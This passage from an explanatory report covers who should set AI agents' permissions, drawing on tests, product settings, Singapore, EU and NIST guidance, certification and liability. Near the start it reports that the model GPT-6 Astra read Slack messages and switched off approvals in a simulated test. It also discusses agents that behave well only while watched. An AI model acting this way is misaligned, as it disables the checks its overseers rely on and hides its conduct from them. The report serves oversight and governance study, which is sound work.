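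The best evidence against the sceptics comes from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol across all the tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a possible evaluation. The models could still have suspected an evaluation without mentioning it, and that could have affected the result. But Astra also read the Slack messages and switched off the approvals in the same simulation, so it didn't behave well throughout.

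Sceptics can reply that an agent's record mostly covers occasions when it had no reason to exceed its permissions. A thousand routine migrations don't show whether it will use someone else's password when that is the only way to finish. A single attempt to get around a limit is also far more informative than a clean run, because a careful agent and one that behaves only while watched will both produce clean runs.

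The worst an agent could do depends on its access as well as its ability. A very capable agent with a command line and a network could do almost unlimited harm, so limits based strictly on the worst case would forbid most of the work people want agents for. A sandbox without a network connection or passwords keeps the potential harm small as long as the isolation holds. The July incidents show that isolation sometimes fails, so an agent's conduct still matters inside a sandbox.

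The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are necessary, but that control should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Experience would still count, but it would not make any permission permanent.

The two views conflict less when actions are separated by how much harm they could do. An agent's record is good evidence about honest mistakes, such as wrong delivery dates, and an agent that rarely makes them can answer delivery questions on its own, however capable it is. The record is much weaker evidence about rare, deliberate overreach, so users shouldn't rely on it to prevent a loss they couldn't survive. The online shop's owner can give the agent more freedom within a fixed limit as its record of checked replies grows. When a stronger model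 arrives, she should first check what the agent's account can reach and remove any access she had left open because she was relying on the old model not to find it.

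## Who should set an agent's permissions?

Suppose the online shop's agent has passed every trial on delivery questions. The trials are evidence about the agent, but even more of them wouldn't settle whether a new part-time employee has the authority to turn off approval for its replies. The owner has the authority to let an untested agent reorganise her own files, but that doesn't make the agent any less likely to lose them.

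### The case for the user

People other than the user can measure the chance of harm *q* and the reviewer's catch rate *d* in the rule for allowing, asking or denying. But the value of the action, the loss if it goes wrong and the burden of a prompt mostly depend on the user. For example, a vendor doesn't know whether a folder holds scratch files or the only copy of someone's wedding photographs.

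Whether an action is authorised also depends on what the user wants. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings probably happen more often than destructive commands, so these figures don't show which developers consider worse. They do suggest that much of oversight is checking the agent's actions against an intention that only the user knows.

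Users also differ in how much risk they accept. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests letting users add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

### Where the user's authority ends

If other people would bear part of the loss, a user who counts only her own share will grant too much permission. In the earlier example, allowing an action with a possible loss of $50,000 was worth −$30.02. If her customers would bear $49,000 of that loss and she would bear $1,000, allowing the same action looks worth $18.98 to her.

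Employees often decide whether to take risks that their employer would bear. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 52.2% worked with proprietary or confidential code, 49.3% with sensitive data and 38.4% on production systems. IMDA's rule of thumb is that a user shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than she has herself. This is only an upper limit, because a company may trust an employee with its customer list without wanting an outside vendor's model to read it.

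In practice, the employer may never get to set an agent's permissions. According to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, people commonly share their own passwords with agents, including their work passwords. The agent then has all the access the employer meant for that person, and the employer's systems may be unable to tell the agent from the person.

Some users also can't judge the risk. For example, IMDA notes that people who "vibe code", or have an agent write software from plain-language requests, may not know enough to review the result. Professional skill only partly solves this problem. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be chance, so an employer can't assume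 that its most careful code reviewers are also careful with permissions.

### How products divide the decision

Claude Code gives the developer of the product, the customer's administrators and the individual user each a part of the decision.

| Who decides | Example | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through a default | New sessions on a Pro plan start in auto mode | Yes, at any time |
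| An administrator | A company removes auto mode, so nobody can select it | No |
| Anthropic, through a fixed rule | A command to delete the home folder never runs without a prompt | No, but she can answer the prompt |
| The individual | A developer switches a running session from auto to Manual | Yes |

Administrators can loosen permissions as well as tighten them. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. But Anthropic notes that terminal sessions ignore a project's shared settings file if it selects auto or bypassPermissions. This presumably prevents a project's author from choosing the risks for everyone who downloads it. Users also can't change the mode by asking Claude in the chat.

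Users often set an agent's permissions at a bad moment. When Claude Code asks for approval to run a single shell command, the prompt can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A developer who wants to get past that one command can change who reviews everything that follows. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, has a different weakness. According to IMDA, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. If permissions depended on risk, the riskier approval would expire first. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking for approval again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

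Before each monthly run of a payroll agent from the Hong Kong company Terminal 3, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the most it may transfer from the bank. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those limits. The description is Terminal 3's own, and IMDA gives no error rates. But under this arrangement, a person responsible for the payroll sets the agent's permissions and has to renew them every month.

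### How much a default decides

Whoever sets a default decides for everyone who never changes it. No one has published a count of how many Claude Code users keep auto mode, but the settings figures Anthropic published for June show that at most 38% of users had left the shell command protection of the old default, Manual, fully in place. Developers change other defaults too, and only 27% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues usually used their tool's default model.

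Defaults still matter. Each interruption in Manual mode gives users a reason to look for another setting. Auto mode rarely gives them one, so more people will probably keep auto than kept Manual, including people who would prefer Manual if they thought about it.

The August switch also moved users to auto, with a notice, if they liked Manual but had never needed to save it as their preference. Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from users who had never considered the question. Their failure to object is weak evidence of consent, so a vendor that changes a default should have good evidence that the new one is safe for people who never open the settings. The vendor also can't know what those people could lose, but a sandbox that is on from the start would limit the loss.

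### What official texts require

Three official texts deal with human control over AI agents or AI systems in general, but none sets a success rate that an agent must reach before it may act alone.

| Text | Status | Measured performance | Stakes | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law for high-risk systems, not yet in application | No threshold | Oversight must match the risks and context | People must be able to override and stop the system |
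| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Tests before release, but no pass mark | Main basis for limiting autonomy | At important checkpoints |
| NIST's concept paper | Draft for comment | Not addressed | Mentioned for sensitive data | Seeks ways to tie actions to a person's authorisation |

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it would normally apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that restyles a like button. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

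The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Confirmation by two people is required only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions, for instance in law enforcement.

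Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that this focus on providers overlooks how design and context cause the bias, and that awareness is hard to enforce. Awareness may also have little effect, since developers who knew of incidents with agents reported reviewing actions less closely than other developers did.

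Singapore's framework, first published in January 2026 and revised in May and June, is more specific about agents. IMDA advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy according to how likely an error is, how much harm it could do and whether anyone could reverse it. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Before release, companies should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly.

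The framework includes an example from Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. To set the agent's initial permissions, Dayos scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes, although Dayos may reconsider some of these once better safeguards have proved effective.

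IMDA also recommends checking the human reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is reliable, so a company would learn more by planting a few harmful requests and seeing whether reviewers reject them. When no supervisor can be reached, the framework advises denying the action by default. An automatic reply telling the agent to use its best judgement, like the one GPT-6 Astra received in AISI's test, instead leaves the decision to the agent.

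NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project on how companies can identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions to a person who authorised them. The project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, says on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page that it has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis.

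NIST doesn't treat more approval prompts as the solution. Its post compares approval fatigue to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one just to make the requests stop. Approvals given out of fatigue no longer show that the user meant to authorise anything.

### Certificates from a third party

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify how much autonomy an agent may have. An *autonomy certificate* would state the highest of their five levels at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The certifier could be a government institute such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

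To obtain a certificate, the developer submits a working agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the certifier issues the certificate, which the developer stores with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it. If the agent fails, the developer must revise the agent or the argument.

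A change in the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer then has to apply again, though a minor change may need only a quick review. Feng and colleagues don't describe how a certifier would withdraw a certificate from an unchanged agent that exceeded its level in real use. Withdrawing it would require someone to report such incidents and a way to notify everyone relying on the certificate.

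The field also lacks a standard way to classify or measure autonomy, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes. Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent first works alone and then gets progressively more help until its success rate reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 82% when a user answers its requests for approval, and 93% when it can also consult the user. It would be at level three, where the user is a consultant. Placing an agent at the lowest level could take five rounds of testing, but a certifier can save effort by starting at the level it expects.

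This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but the certificate is supposed to limit how freely it acts. An agent might normally consult its user but still succeed when nobody answers. The evaluation would place it at level five, although its developer designed it for level three. The certifier would need separate tests of whether the agent waits for its user's answer.

Frequent changes to agents are probably the biggest practical obstacle to certifying them. A new model can arrive within months, and a user can add a tool to an agent in minutes. If every change required a new review, most agents in use would soon lack a valid certificate. But if certifiers ignored small changes, a certificate could cover an agent that had since gained access to a live database.

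Even a valid certificate would settle only part of the question, because an agent's level doesn't show how often it makes mistakes. A certificate could limit what developers offer, but the user and her employer would still have to decide what the agent may access.

### Who answers for the harm

If an agent harms a customer, the company that deployed it will usually be held responsible, regardless of who or what approved the action. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that companies remain legally accountable for their agents' actions even though following the framework is voluntary. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible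 for its own actions. The case concerned a chatbot's statements and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that issued a wrong refund.

When a user approved the action, her approval mainly affects how she and her employer share the blame. An employee who approved deleting a named customer table is in a weak position. But approving `cargo build` is poor evidence that she accepted the risk, because she had no way to see what the command would do. Approval may also weaken a claim against the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for certain kinds of damage without proving negligence. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and a vendor might argue that clicking "allow" was such a fault.

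**When an automated reviewer approved the action,** no person made the decision, and software can't be held liable. The company is still responsible to the customer. Whether it can recover the money from the vendor depends largely on their contract, since companies can't claim compensation under the directive. IMDA advises companies to check how these contracts cover security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if there are gaps. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, so a customer would probably struggle to argue that the company had promised more.

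A user may be bound by what an agent did even if nobody approved it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. The act was written in 1999 with much simpler programs in mind, and courts may treat an agent that ignored its instructions differently. But a user who lets an agent shop overnight shouldn't expect to be able to cancel a purchase just because she was asleep when the agent made it.

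All of these arguments depend on a record of what happened, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing agents' actions. If the agent used a developer's own account, the log may show only that the developer deleted the table. IMDA therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and recording whether the agent acted independently or on someone's behalf. The company should also record who or what approved each consequential action, and what the approval prompt showed.
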